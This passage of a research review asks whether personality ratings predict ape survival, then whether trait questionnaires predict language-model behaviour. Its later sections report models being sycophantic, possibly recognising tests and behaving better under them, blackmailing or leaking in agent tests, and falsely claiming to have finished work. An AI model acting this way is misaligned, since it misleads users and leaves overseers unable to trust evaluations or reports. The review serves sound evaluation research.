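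Defenders of prediction can reasonably reply that a long follow-up makes the health explanation less likely. The chimpanzee results are also weak evidence against it. If keepers had been marking down males that looked ill, extraversion should also have predicted survival, since the items "lazy" and "depressed" lower the extraversion score. It didn't, though the estimate was imprecise. The gorilla and orang-utan studies don't provide even this weak evidence, because illness could easily have lowered the ratings that predicted survival.

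A defender should not explain away real traits that predict nothing by counting only successes, because researchers could then try one outcome after another until something worked. Cronbach and Meehl insist that nobody can keep claiming that a test measures a trait after repeated negative results. A better reply is that each trait should be tested against an outcome that it ought to affect. Conscientiousness, for example, might need a test of persistence. But then a link with survival is not a general test of trait ratings.

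This example uses invented numbers to show how much a link between gentleness ratings and survival should change a researcher's mind. Suppose keepers' ratings reflect either nothing real, the animals' health, or their gentleness. The second column of the table shows the probability the researcher assigns to each explanation before the study, and the third shows the chance of finding that animals rated gentle live longer if that explanation is true.

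| What the ratings reflect | Belief before the study | Chance of finding a link | Belief after a link | Belief after no link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing real | 40% | 2.5% | 3% | 55% |
| Health | 20% | 60% | 41% | 11% |
| Gentleness | 40% | 40% | 55% | 34% |

Bayes' rule gives the last two columns. To find the belief in gentleness after a link, multiply the second and third columns in its row, then divide by the sum of the same product for all three rows:

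(0.40 × 0.40) / (0.40 × 0.025 + 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.40) = 0.16 / 0.29 ≈ 0.55

Finding the link raises the researcher's belief that the ratings carry some information, about either health or gentleness, from 60% to 97%. The belief that they measure gentleness rises only from 40% to 55%, because the health explanation also predicts the link. If the study finds no link, that belief falls from 40% to 34%, a small drop for a study that may have taken twenty years.

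Now suppose the researcher skips the survival study. Observers who haven't seen the ratings count how often each animal attacks or grooms others, and the counts match the ratings. Let the chance of a match be 2.5% if the ratings reflect nothing real, 10% if they reflect health and 80% if they reflect gentleness. The probability that the ratings reflect gentleness then rises from 40% to 91%. If the counts are so unreliable that gentleness would produce a match only 30% of the time, that probability still rises to 80%. Adding a survival link to the original match leaves it at about 91%, because the link makes the health explanation more likely and pure error less likely.

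Different starting numbers would give different results, and a researcher who is certain that health played no part would learn much more from survival data. Recorded behaviour doesn't always match ratings either, as with the friendliness ratings of Japanese macaques. Altschul and colleagues cite a comparison in which ratings of chimpanzees were more reliable than behavioural coding, so a mismatch could be the observers' fault.

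Researchers could get some of the advantages of both methods by predicting behaviour. Before a zoo combines two groups of chimpanzees, for example, keepers could rate the males for gentleness, and observers who don't know the ratings could count the fights over the following months. "Gentle" plainly ought to cover how often a male fights, but the ratings would still have to predict fights better than a count of each male's past fights does.

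## When a rating predicts for another reason

A rating can predict how long an ape lives even if the rated trait does not affect survival. The primate studies raise five other explanations for such a link. Each would produce its own pattern in the data, which researchers can look for.

### Reverse influence

In reverse influence, the cause of the later outcome is already present and affects the rating. For example, a hidden illness may make an ape listless, so its keepers rate it as unhappy.

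Weiss raised this possibility for the orang-utans. He told Live Science that low happiness might be an early sign of health problems that ordinary screening misses, in which case zoos could examine animals with low ratings more often. He also called keepers' impressions valid indicators of an animal's welfare. They would still be valid if hidden illness explained the link, but the keepers would have been detecting disease rather than unhappiness.

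Researchers can check whether hidden illness explains the link between ratings and survival by ignoring deaths that come soon after the rating. Suppose keepers rate 200 apes and put half in a happy group and half in an unhappy one. Ten apes have an unnoticed illness, eight of them in the unhappy group, and all ten die within two years. Three other apes in each group die every year. After seven years the unhappy group has lost 8 + 21 = 29 apes and the happy group 2 + 21 = 23. If the researchers count only deaths after the first two years, each group has lost 15, and the ratings no longer predict survival.

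Two years may not be long enough. A fast-growing cancer would become apparent in that time, but heart disease can develop over many years, so it is better to try several waiting periods, chosen beforehand. If hidden illness explains the link, it should fade as the wait gets longer, while a lasting trait should keep predicting deaths at about the same strength.

This would be a weak test for the orang-utans. The 25 deaths came, on average, about halfway through the follow-up, so they were probably spread fairly evenly. A two-year wait would then leave about 18 deaths, so few that the link could easily look weaker or stronger by chance. The chimpanzee study has many more deaths and a longer follow-up, so the same check would be much more informative there.

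### Confounding by age

Confounding happens when a third factor is related to both the rating and the outcome and creates a link between them. Age is the most obvious possible confounder in survival studies.

The clearest case is openness in female chimpanzees. Females rated one standard deviation higher had 0.77 times the risk of dying, but Altschul and colleagues also found that young chimpanzees were much higher in openness than old ones. The age-adjusted scores, which compare each animal with the typical score for its age, deal with this. The typical scores come from a generalized additive model, which builds one curve from many short pieces and penalises sharp bends. The ratings determine the shape of the curve, but it doesn't twist to pass through each animal's score. With invented numbers, the adjustment can reverse the order of two females:

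| | Age when rated | Rated openness | Typical for that age | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female A | 10 | 4.8 | 5.2 | −0.4 |
| Female B | 28 | 4.4 | 3.9 | +0.5 |

The survival analysis compares animals at the same current age, but keepers may have rated them at very different ages. Suppose keepers rated females A and B in 1995. B turned 30 in 1997 and A in 2015. If zoo care improved in between, A's risk of death at 30 was lower for a reason unrelated to curiosity. A also has the higher unadjusted score because keepers rated her when she was young. Openness would then predict survival because a higher score indicates a later year of birth.

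After the adjustment, the hazard ratio for openness was 0.82 and no longer statistically significant. But the adjustment removed only about a quarter of the link on the logarithmic scale, and the p-value rose only from about 0.05 to about 0.07. The result was already weak before the adjustment, since it was one of twelve comparisons. Altschul and colleagues conclude that they can't tell whether openness protects females or is a proxy for age, which seems right. The agreeableness result in males became slightly stronger after the same adjustment, so age is a poor explanation for it.

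A curve through ratings of different chimpanzees also mixes changes with age and differences between generations. Researchers can separate these by rating the same animals again. *Sex differences in longitudinal personality stability in chimpanzees* describes a study in which people rated 51 chimpanzees twice, an average of 6.8 years apart, and reports some evidence that conscientiousness and extraversion fell. A single rating may therefore be out of date long before a 24-year follow-up ends.

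### Criterion contamination

Criterion contamination means that the rating, or the person who made it, affects the outcome or how people record it. Zoos control an ape's food, medical care and companions, so this can happen in many ways. A keeper who is fond of an orang-utan may notice sooner that it has stopped eating. Staff influence both husbandry and births. *Factors influencing the well-being and longevity of captive female orangutans* (Cocks, 2007) identified aspects of husbandry that appeared critical to long-term survival and found that giving birth was one of the most dangerous events in a captive female's life.

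Euthanasia is the most direct way for a rating to predict death for another reason. A zoo records the date of death accurately, but if its staff chose the date, it depends partly on their opinion of the animal. *Quality-of-Life Assessments in Zoo Animals* (Campbell-Ward, 2023) reviews the forms that some zoos use to judge how well an animal's life is going. Zoos have used them mostly for old, large and popular mammals, and mostly to help decide on end-of-life care, including when to euthanise. Lambeth, Schapiro and colleagues (2013) worked on guidelines for such decisions in captive primates in *Establishing ‘quality of life’ parameters using behavioural guidelines for humane euthanasia*.

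These judgements depend on who makes them. Campbell-Ward cites a study in which zoo vets and pathologists gave old zoo animals higher scores than interns, surgeons and anaesthetists gave the same animals. Emotion can also delay euthanasia, especially for animals that people find cute. If keepers rate the animals they love as happier, and zoos keep those animals alive longer, happiness ratings will predict survival.

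The orang-utan study is particularly vulnerable to this problem. One of its four questions asked how happy the rater would be to live as that animal for a week. Campbell-Ward describes a quality-of-life scale from "a good life" to "a life not worth living", with euthanasia the only humane option for animals at the bottom that staff can't help. The two judgements are nearly the same, so an orang-utan whose keepers would have hated to be in its place was probably also closer to being put down, at least if those keepers had a say in the decision.

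Researchers can check this by recording which animals vets euthanised and counting other deaths separately. This may leave few other deaths to study, since vets probably euthanise many old apes that would soon have died anyway. Hiding the completed forms from vets also helps, but keepers can still act on the opinions they recorded.

A better check is to compare raters who make decisions about an animal with equally knowledgeable raters who don't. Some of the volunteers and researchers who rated the gorillas, for example, presumably had no say in the animals' care. If contamination explains the link, ratings from the decision-makers should predict survival better.

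Contamination can also hide a link between ratings and outcomes. If zoos followed Weiss's suggestion and gave extra check-ups to orang-utans with low ratings, vets would catch some illnesses earlier, and low ratings could stop predicting early death. A researcher who didn't know about the check-ups might conclude that the ratings were worthless.

### Common causes

Something else, such as genes, may also affect both the trait and the lifespan, even if the trait has no effect on how long the animal lives. *Subjective well-being and its relationship to personality in animals* (Weiss and Robinson, 2020) describes a study of 128 zoo chimpanzees in which about 40% of the variation in well-being ratings was heritable. Nearly all of the overlap between well-being and dominance came from genes that affected both.

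That result connects two ratings. To explain the survival findings, the same genes would also have to affect lifespan. Genes also look like a poor explanation for the agreeableness result. In an earlier study of 202 zoo chimpanzees, which Weiss and Robinson also describe, dominance was the only one of the six dimensions that was clearly heritable. But Altschul and colleagues cite two later studies in which ratings were heritable, so genes remain a possible explanation.

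A rating may also predict an outcome because the animal's surroundings affect both. Weiss suggested to Live Science that an unhappy orang-utan might be living in a stressful place that also shortens its life. There is some evidence against this for chimpanzees. Weiss and Robinson report that features of the enclosure, such as crowding, explained little or nothing about well-being ratings beyond the animals' sex, age and personality. However, crowding is a crude measure of stress, and bad surroundings may have changed the animals' personalities.

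Early life could also be a common cause, but only if it is related to the outcome as well as the rating. Among the chimpanzees with detailed records, Altschul and colleagues found no link between survival and how humans had reared them. Males born in the wild had 1.40 times other males' risk of death, but the interval of 0.68 to 2.90 is too wide to rule out a large effect.

The reviewers of the article by Altschul and colleagues proposed a broader common cause, which biologists call life-history strategy. An animal can put more of its energy into competing and mating early or more into repairing its body. Captive chimpanzees face few outside dangers, so they mostly die when their bodies fail. A male that puts more energy into repair than into competition would then be gentle and long-lived, but his gentleness would not be the cause of his long life.

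One way to test whether genes explain the link is to look at relatives. If the same genes make males agreeable and long-lived, a male with agreeable brothers should tend to live longer than his own rating predicts. Brothers raised together also share surroundings, so the comparison works best for brothers raised in different zoos. Even then, a brother's rating may improve the prediction only because the male's own rating is imprecise. The best test of whether surroundings explain the link is an experiment, such as moving some apes to better enclosures and comparing them with those still waiting to move.

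### A good general impression

A keeper who thinks well of an animal may rate it favourably on every trait, including "gentle", "inventive" and "helpful", which psychologists call the halo effect. A high rating for "gentle" would then reflect the keeper's general opinion of the animal.

In two studies of brown capuchins and chimpanzees, staff and researchers who worked with the animals filled in the usual four questions about well-being and a longer form about welfare, which covered health, stress, mental stimulation and social relationships. Scores on the two forms correlated above 0.9, and all the items formed a single dimension. Weiss and Robinson consider this good evidence that both forms measure the same real quality.

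The correlation seems too high for that to be the whole explanation. If two measures have independent errors, their correlation can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities, so two forms with a reliability of 0.8 could correlate at 0.8 at most. A correlation above 0.9 means either that the forms were more reliable than any of the six dimensions in the Japanese chimpanzee ratings, or that raters carried the same mistaken opinions from one form to the other.

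Chimpanzees with higher happiness scores regurgitated their food less, ate faeces and drank urine less often, and spent more time near others. The first three habits would make a bad impression on anyone, so these differences are just as consistent with a general opinion of the animal as with an accurate judgement of its happiness.

Conversation can spread one keeper's impression to the others. The reviewers of the chimpanzee study objected that the ratings are not independent because zoo staff talk about their animals. In *Infant rhesus macaque (Macaca mulatta) personality and subjective well-being*, researchers told the raters of 55 infants to keep their ratings private. This rule is sensible, but it can't remove the influence of months of earlier conversation.

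If a halo effect, meaning the keeper's general impression of an animal, explained the survival results, every flattering dimension should predict a longer life, but in gorillas only one of four did. The chimpanzee evidence is stronger because the hazard ratio for agreeableness compares males with equal scores on the other five dimensions, and a keeper's liking for a male should have raised those scores too. A chance association would also appear in just one dimension, so these results count against a halo effect but don't show that agreeableness matters.

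Some monkey results don't fit an explanation based on raters' general impressions either. The review by Norman and colleagues includes a study of small South American monkeys in which animals rated as playful and animals rated as aggressive both had more of the stress hormone cortisol in their faeces, even though only the first rating is flattering. There is no such evidence for orang-utans, because the survival study used only the well-being form.

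In 1959, the psychologists Campbell and Fiske proposed a more thorough check, which is to measure several traits in several ways. Researchers might rate gentleness and playfulness, and have observers count fights and bouts of play. If gentleness ratings are more closely related to the counts of fights than to playfulness ratings, they probably reflect something more specific than a good opinion of the animal.

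Weiss and Robinson use an experiment on rats to show why one measure isn't enough, even an objective one. In the 1940s researchers damaged a small region of rats' brains, and the rats ate until they were obese. The researchers concluded that the region signals fullness and that the rats were always hungry. In 1950 Miller and colleagues found that the damaged rats pulled less hard for food than normal rats, ate less when they had to lift a heavy lid, and were less willing to eat bitter food. The earlier researchers had measured eating correctly but were wrong to describe it as hunger.

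### Which explanations leave a rating useful

For a zoo choosing which animals to examine more often, a rating is useful if it gives staff new information about an animal's future. A rating that reflects hidden illness does this, and is arguably more valuable than a measure of happiness because vets can look for the illness and treat it. A rating that reflects a keeper's general impression of the animal may also be useful, but if that impression accounts for the predictions, keepers could answer a few questions instead of 54.

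Confounding by age makes the rating useless for this purpose, since the zoo already knows how old its animals are. Contamination is worse, because the rating predicts what the staff will do. A zoo that treated the prediction as independent evidence about an ape's health might give up on the ape sooner and so make the prediction come true.

With a common cause, by contrast, the rating may measure exactly the trait it names. A male rated gentle could in fact be gentle and likely to live longer, but it would be a mistake to expect him to live even longer if keepers made him gentler.

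The table lists a sign of each explanation and the most practical check.

| Explanation | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse influence | The link is strongest for deaths soon after the rating | Start counting deaths two or more years after the rating |
| Confounding by age | Scores rise or fall with age at rating | Compare each animal with the typical score for its age |
| Criterion contamination | Raters who make decisions about the animals predict survival best | Count euthanasia separately and use raters with no say in care |
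| Common cause | Relatives or animals living together are alike in both rating and lifespan | Compare relatives raised apart, or improve the surroundings of some animals |
| General impression | Every flattering dimension predicts survival | Analyse all dimensions together and measure several traits in several ways |

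## Do trait scores predict what language models do outside the test?

Most research on trait scores for language models compares a score, usually from a questionnaire, with the model's behaviour in another task that the same researchers chose. That outcome is less independent than the date of an ape's death. Most of these studies find that questionnaire scores predict little.

### Why the questionnaire and the task need separate conversations

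Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 11 models two kinds of questionnaire. One measured the Big Five, the broad traits psychologists use most often to describe people: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The other came from the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that the best predictor of an action is the intention to do it. A Big Five item might be about whether the model is "someone who is cautious", while the matching intention item, "I intend to flip cards carefully", is about a single card game.

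The models then did four tasks. A card game measured risk-taking. A test modelled on Solomon Asch's conformity experiments measured sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what others say. An honesty task tested whether the models' stated confidence was justified, and a version of the Implicit Association Test tested for stereotyped word pairings.

For each model, the researchers varied the randomness setting, the system prompt (standing instructions given before the user's first message) and a few other details. This gave about 54 runs per task. The correlations are across those runs, so they don't show whether a model with more honest answers on the questionnaire is more honest than another model. It is like rating one chimpanzee on 54 days and asking whether it fights more on the days when it gets a higher rating.

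When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the planned-behaviour questions predicted behaviour about as well as they do for people, with an average correlation of 0.40 across the card game, sycophancy and honesty tasks. The Big Five's best correlations on these tasks were only 0.06 to 0.07. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, three were significant at the 5% level, and two of those were in the wrong direction. About four would be expected by chance.

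Kocielnik and colleagues then ran the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations. The last column of the table shows how similar a model's behaviour was with and without the questionnaire in the conversation.

| Task | Correlation, same conversation | Correlation, separate conversations | Behaviour with and without the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |
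| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |

The questionnaire and the behavior test should be in separate conversations because a language model produces each reply from all the text before it, including its own earlier answers. If the model has already said that it intends to resist group pressure, a reply that resists it is a natural continuation. A keeper's ratings can't cause this kind of criterion contamination because the chimpanzee never reads them. People don't normally give a chatbot a questionnaire before using it, so a link between scores and behavior that exists only within one conversation doesn't help predict ordinary use.

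Sycophancy is the clearest case. Its correlation with questionnaire scores disappeared when the two were measured in separate conversations, and sycophancy itself changed when the questionnaire was absent. For Qwen 235B, the correlation in the last column was −0.96, so the settings that made it most sycophantic with the questionnaire present made it least sycophantic without it.

The link for honesty mostly survived, which is the study's best evidence that questionnaire answers can reflect something lasting. However, the paired conversations still shared a system prompt and other settings, which might have affected both the answers and the behaviour.

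The implicit bias link also survived but was negative. When a model's answers expressed a stronger intention to sort words without bias, its sorting was more stereotyped. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as agreeing with theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. But the usual correlation in people is weakly positive, so a positive result could have counted as agreement too. A stable negative link might still help with prediction, but it is evidence against taking the answers at face value.

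When the researchers pooled the tasks, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clear positive link between questionnaire answers and behaviour across separate conversations. Giving models character descriptions made their questionnaire answers more consistent from one conversation to the next but didn't restore the link for any of the other nine.

### Checks against human raters and word counts

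One explanation for these failures is that the Big Five describe people, and language models differ from each other in other ways. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this by writing 300 questions about things that chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of the 25 models answered every question 30 times, each time in a new conversation. The answers formed five dimensions:

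- responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request)
- deference (staying within the request and withholding judgement)
- boldness (being original and opinionated)
- guardedness (being cautious and refusing ambiguous requests)
- verbosity (adding preambles, disclaimers and offers)

This questionnaire is excellent by the usual internal checks. Each dimension had a reliability of at least 0.93, and the same five dimensions appeared in both halves of the data.

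To compare the questionnaire scores with the models' behavior, Contreras gave every model 20 ordinary requests and collected 2,500 replies, then paid 151 people to rate a sample of 300 replies on the same five dimensions. The average correlation between the questionnaire scores and the human ratings was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18).

Unreliable human ratings can explain only part of the mismatch between questionnaire scores and human ratings. Guardedness was the dimension people rated most consistently, with a reliability of 0.62, so a perfect questionnaire could have correlated with the ratings at up to about 0.78, but the actual correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored about two standard deviations below average on guardedness on the questionnaire, but human raters put it slightly above average.

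The result for verbosity was better, at 0.40, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70. Even the models' verbosity scores barely predicted how many words they wrote (0.12).

Contreras also had three language models judge the replies. On responsiveness, questionnaire scores correlated at 0.53 with these judges' ratings but only 0.18 with those of the human raters, who had seen a sample of the same replies. The difference is barely significant at the 5% level, and it is one of several comparisons the study could have made. If it holds up, it suggests that a model's questionnaire answers and a model's judgements can share a mistake, as two keepers' ratings of the same animal can. Researchers who checked one only against the other could then mistake a shared error for evidence that both are accurate.

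Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, used tasks closer to what people ask chatbots to do. They gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and compared the scores of 16 of them with their behaviour. To measure sexism, they asked for reference letters for 24 women and 24 men and counted words such as "warm" and "leader" that writers tend to use more for one sex. For racism, they asked where a white or a Black person moving to a large American city should live, and compared the income, rent and unemployment of the recommended neighbourhoods. For morality, they asked for advice on dilemmas.

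The questionnaires looked sound when compared with each other. Models with higher sexism scores also had higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47), as people do. But no score had more than a weak correlation in the expected direction with the matching behaviour, and the correlations for sexism and racism were negative, ranging from weak to strong. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with words about warmth and generosity.

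With 16 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant at the 5% level, so the weaker results are compatible with no relation. A plausible explanation for the negative correlations is that developers train models to reject statements that are obviously about sexism, such as "Women are too easily offended", while a request for a reference letter is not obviously about sexism. Within a family of models, the larger ones also tended to have lower racism scores and steer Black users more strongly towards worse neighbourhoods. Size might cause both, if larger models are better at giving the acceptable answer and also learn more of the associations in their training text.

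These two studies do well on independence because the human raters saw replies without the questionnaire scores, and a word count doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the model. Their evidence is weaker on time order because they measured traits and behavior at about the same time.

### Whether a score adds to what researchers already know

A language model's trait score should improve on predictions made from other facts, such as how other models behave. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) includes this comparison in its study of nine behavioural tests and 12 entries. Six entries are small or mid-sized models, and the other six are three leading models, each run with and without extra reasoning.

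Each test had many conditions. In the sycophancy test, each condition was a subject such as law or biology. The researchers measured how often a model dropped a correct answer in that subject when a user objected, and they also asked the model to predict this rate. The table gives average correlations between predicted and measured rates.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with behaviour |
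|---|---|
| The model's answers about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answers about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answers about AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| The average behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

Judging by the other rows, the answers seem to reflect general knowledge of how chatbots behave rather than anything particular to the model, although a correlation of 0.24 would look like modest success without those rows for comparison. Asking about the model itself rather than about AI agents in general did make one difference. It lowered the predicted rates by 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1, on tests where a high rate is harmful.

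Blandfort and Pawar cite five studies in which stated preferences or values predicted behaviour in particular settings, but note that earlier work lacked this comparison. The same objection applies to the within-conversation results of Kocielnik and colleagues.

On two tests of whether an agent keeps to its policy rules, most of the reliable variation was specific to each model. The average behaviour of other models correlated with a model's own at only −0.09 and 0.38, and the models' answers about themselves did no better overall. A good trait score could predict these differences between models, but none of the methods captured much of them.

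Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, scored traits from behaviour instead. They gathered 345,667 records of AI agents at work, covering 80 models, and analysed a sample of 27,803. Researchers and companies had made these records for 21 public benchmarks, not to measure personality. After removing the effects of the task and the surrounding software, the team found six dimensions, including how often a model states a plan and how much it writes as if working alongside the reader.

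Big Five questionnaire scores were nearly useless for predicting these. The average absolute correlation was 0.11. Judging from the article's p-values, about 65 models had both kinds of score, and unrelated scores for that many models would give an average of about 0.10.

The behavioural scores did relate to an outcome, as models that planned more succeeded at more tasks (0.38). Zhao and colleagues conclude that planning helps, but newer models also plan more (0.42) and are better at most things. This is the same problem as confounding by age in the apes. A better test would check whether planning predicts success among models released at about the same time. The planning score and the success rate also come from the same pool of runs, and an agent may well write tidier plans when a task is going smoothly.

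### Training models to sound warm

All these studies rely on differences that already exist between models or settings, so some other factor could explain any link they find. With language models, researchers can avoid much of this problem by changing a trait on purpose, which is hard to do with a chimpanzee.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies, taken from real conversations, in a warmer style without changing the content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, and human raters confirmed that these models sounded warmer. They compared each warm model with its original on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

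The warm models made more mistakes. The article's headline figure is an increase of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the averages are near or below the bottom of that range. On plain questions, the error rate rose by 7.4 points, from original rates of between 4% and 35%. The increase was 11.9 points when the researchers added a sentence in which the user expressed sadness, and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France. The highest figures in the range presumably come from particular models and kinds of question.

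Scores on standard knowledge and mathematics benchmarks hardly changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on one. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. A developer looking only at these benchmarks would have missed the extra errors, so a warmth score could, in principle, add to what developers already know.

The team also trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, neutral style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the warm models' mistakes. Telling a model to be warm in its system prompt had an effect similar to warmth training, but smaller and less consistent.

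It is less certain that warmth itself caused the errors. The rewriting instructions, printed in the earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), asked for caring language and for replies that validate the user's feelings, which is close to agreeing with the user. The training may have taught the models to agree more, with the friendly tone as a by-product. Comparing them with the cold models can't rule this out, because the cold models' replies lacked both the friendly tone and the validation.

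The experiment also doesn't show that the warmer of two released models is less accurate. They may differ in size and training, and a company that works hard on tone may work hard on accuracy too. To find out, researchers would have to score released models for warmth and check whether the scores predict errors better than benchmark results do.

Deliberately modifying a model can also change its trait scores without changing its behaviour. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports that shifting models' internal activity in directions built from descriptions of a trait changed their questionnaire answers but almost never their behaviour. A developer could therefore make a model score as more cautious on a questionnaire without reducing the risks it takes.

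### Matching narrow scores with narrow outcomes

Defenders of trait scores can reply that many of these tests were unfair. The Big Five describe how someone tends to behave across many situations, so we shouldn't expect them to predict choices in one card game. According to Kocielnik and colleagues, even in people, correlations between personality traits and specific behaviours rarely exceed 0.20, while intentions to do a specific thing correlate with doing it at about 0.47. They recommend asking about the particular behaviour whenever researchers know in advance what they want to predict.

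The principle is sound, and it also works in the other direction: a broad score needs a broad outcome. Suppose a trait score correlates 0.15 with behaviour on any one occasion, and behaviour on one occasion correlates 0.10 with behaviour on another. The correlation between the score and the average behaviour over k occasions is

0.15 × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.10))

For 20 occasions, this is 0.39. Averaging over occasions helps in the same way as averaging over keepers. A score that looks useless for predicting behaviour in one card game might therefore predict risk-taking in general fairly well.

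Broad trait scores predicted behavior poorly even in two studies that sampled each model's behavior across many situations. Contreras averaged each model's ratings over many replies to 20 different requests. Zhao and colleagues had about 350 runs per model, spread over 12 kinds of task. Both found correlations of about 0.1.

The evidence on narrow scores is mixed. In *AgentHabit* (2026), 14 models answered questions about specific habits, such as what an agent does when it can't meet all of a user's requirements. Their answers matched their most common behaviour on 50.9% of the questions, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. But a guess based on how most models behave would probably beat random guessing too.

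Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, matched their test of behavior to a questionnaire about as closely as possible. They turned 155 questionnaire statements into 2,262 requests for advice, each with one option that fits the statement and one that goes against it. In one request, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings. For the comparison with the questionnaire, the researchers used only requests where people disagreed about the best advice.

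All 25 models scored in the lower half of the questionnaire's impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. This is weak evidence of a mismatch, because the middle of a seven-point scale doesn't correspond to choosing the impulsive option half the time. The more serious problem is that models with higher impulsiveness scores didn't reliably give more impulsive advice than models with lower scores.

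Unstable behaviour doesn't seem to be the main reason for such gaps. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) also built its questionnaire and scenarios from the same items, and the two differed by 22.7 percentage points on average. But when the researchers split the scenarios into halves, the two halves gave almost the same profile of a model's behaviour (0.93), so the behaviour was consistent enough to predict even though the questionnaire didn't predict it.

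A score from test scenarios should predict better because it samples the behaviour in question, but this isn't guaranteed either. Blandfort and Pawar generated new scenarios from descriptions of their tests and measured the models' behaviour in them. Behaviour in the new scenarios correlated with behaviour in the original tests at only 0.14 on average. The exception was a test of serious misconduct by agents, including blackmail and leaking information, where the correlation was 0.56.

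Narrow matching also limits what a question can predict. A question about flipping cards in one game may predict card-flipping, but it gives little reason to expect caution with a customer's money. Developers most need warning about situations they haven't thought of, and they can't write matching questions for those. A broad trait score would be useful in such situations, but the evidence for broad scores is weakest there.

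### Elapsed time, real users and outside records

None of these studies let much time pass between the score and the behaviour. The short gap matters less than it does for apes in one respect, because a fixed version of a model doesn't age or fall ill. But after release, developers revise system prompts and connect models to new tools, and users find new things to ask for. A test completed within a week would miss the effects of these changes. Warmth training, for example, might do little harm in a model that answers coding questions but a lot in one that later becomes popular as a companion.

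The requests also came from researchers or benchmark designers rather than ordinary users. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias their estimate in either direction. The real harm would be smaller if messages that combine sadness, a personal disclosure and a factual question are rare, as they may be, but conversations on companion apps may be far more emotional than those the team used for training, which would make the harm larger. Models may also recognise that they are being tested, and Blandfort and Pawar note that their controls can't detect this. Some leading models showed almost no misbehaviour in their agent tests, but it is unclear whether those models would behave as well in real use.

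In nearly every study, the researchers also chose the outcome and arranged the scoring. In the warmth experiment, GPT-4o marked the answers, though the team checked its marks against human ones. The success rates that Zhao and colleagues used come closest to an outside record, because they already existed from other people's benchmarks. The same article describes what personality psychologists call life outcomes, the records a person accumulates in the world, such as a medical history. For a language model, the nearest equivalent would be how often it misbehaves in conversations with real users, recorded by people who haven't seen its trait scores.

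## Misbehaviour rates after release as a criterion

In 2026, OpenAI researchers forecast how often a new model would misbehave with real users, then counted how often it did after release. They call this method deployment simulation. It doesn't use trait scores, but the misbehaviour rates counted after release are probably the best published outcome for testing such scores.

### How the simulation works

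In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations between users and the current model, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and add any important ones to the list.
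4. For each kind of misbehaviour, fix the instructions for a grader, a language model acting as judge. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

If a user has sent three messages about a tax form, the unreleased model receives those messages and the old model's answers, and writes the next answer. Nobody has to invent a test question, and the model has little reason to treat the conversation as a test. When asked to sort conversations into tests and real use, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For ordinary test suites the figure was at least 98.9%.

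The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four successive models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data, excluding business accounts and conversations with attached files. The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are kinds of content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern the model's own conduct, such as claiming to have finished work that it hadn't done.

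The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use these later forecasts, which were made after the release. Registering them before seeing the outcomes serves most of the purpose of rating first, although the researchers could have heard during those six weeks how GPT-5.4 was behaving. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 long after those models were released.

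### What the forecasts got right

The team compared the simulation with a set of difficult prompts, real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already uses this set in its safety reports, but it covers only nine of the 20 categories, all of them disallowed content. Over three releases, the rates in these nine categories changed 27 times, 13 of them by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these 13 changes (92%), and the difficult prompts predicted 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation predicted the direction of 84% of large changes.

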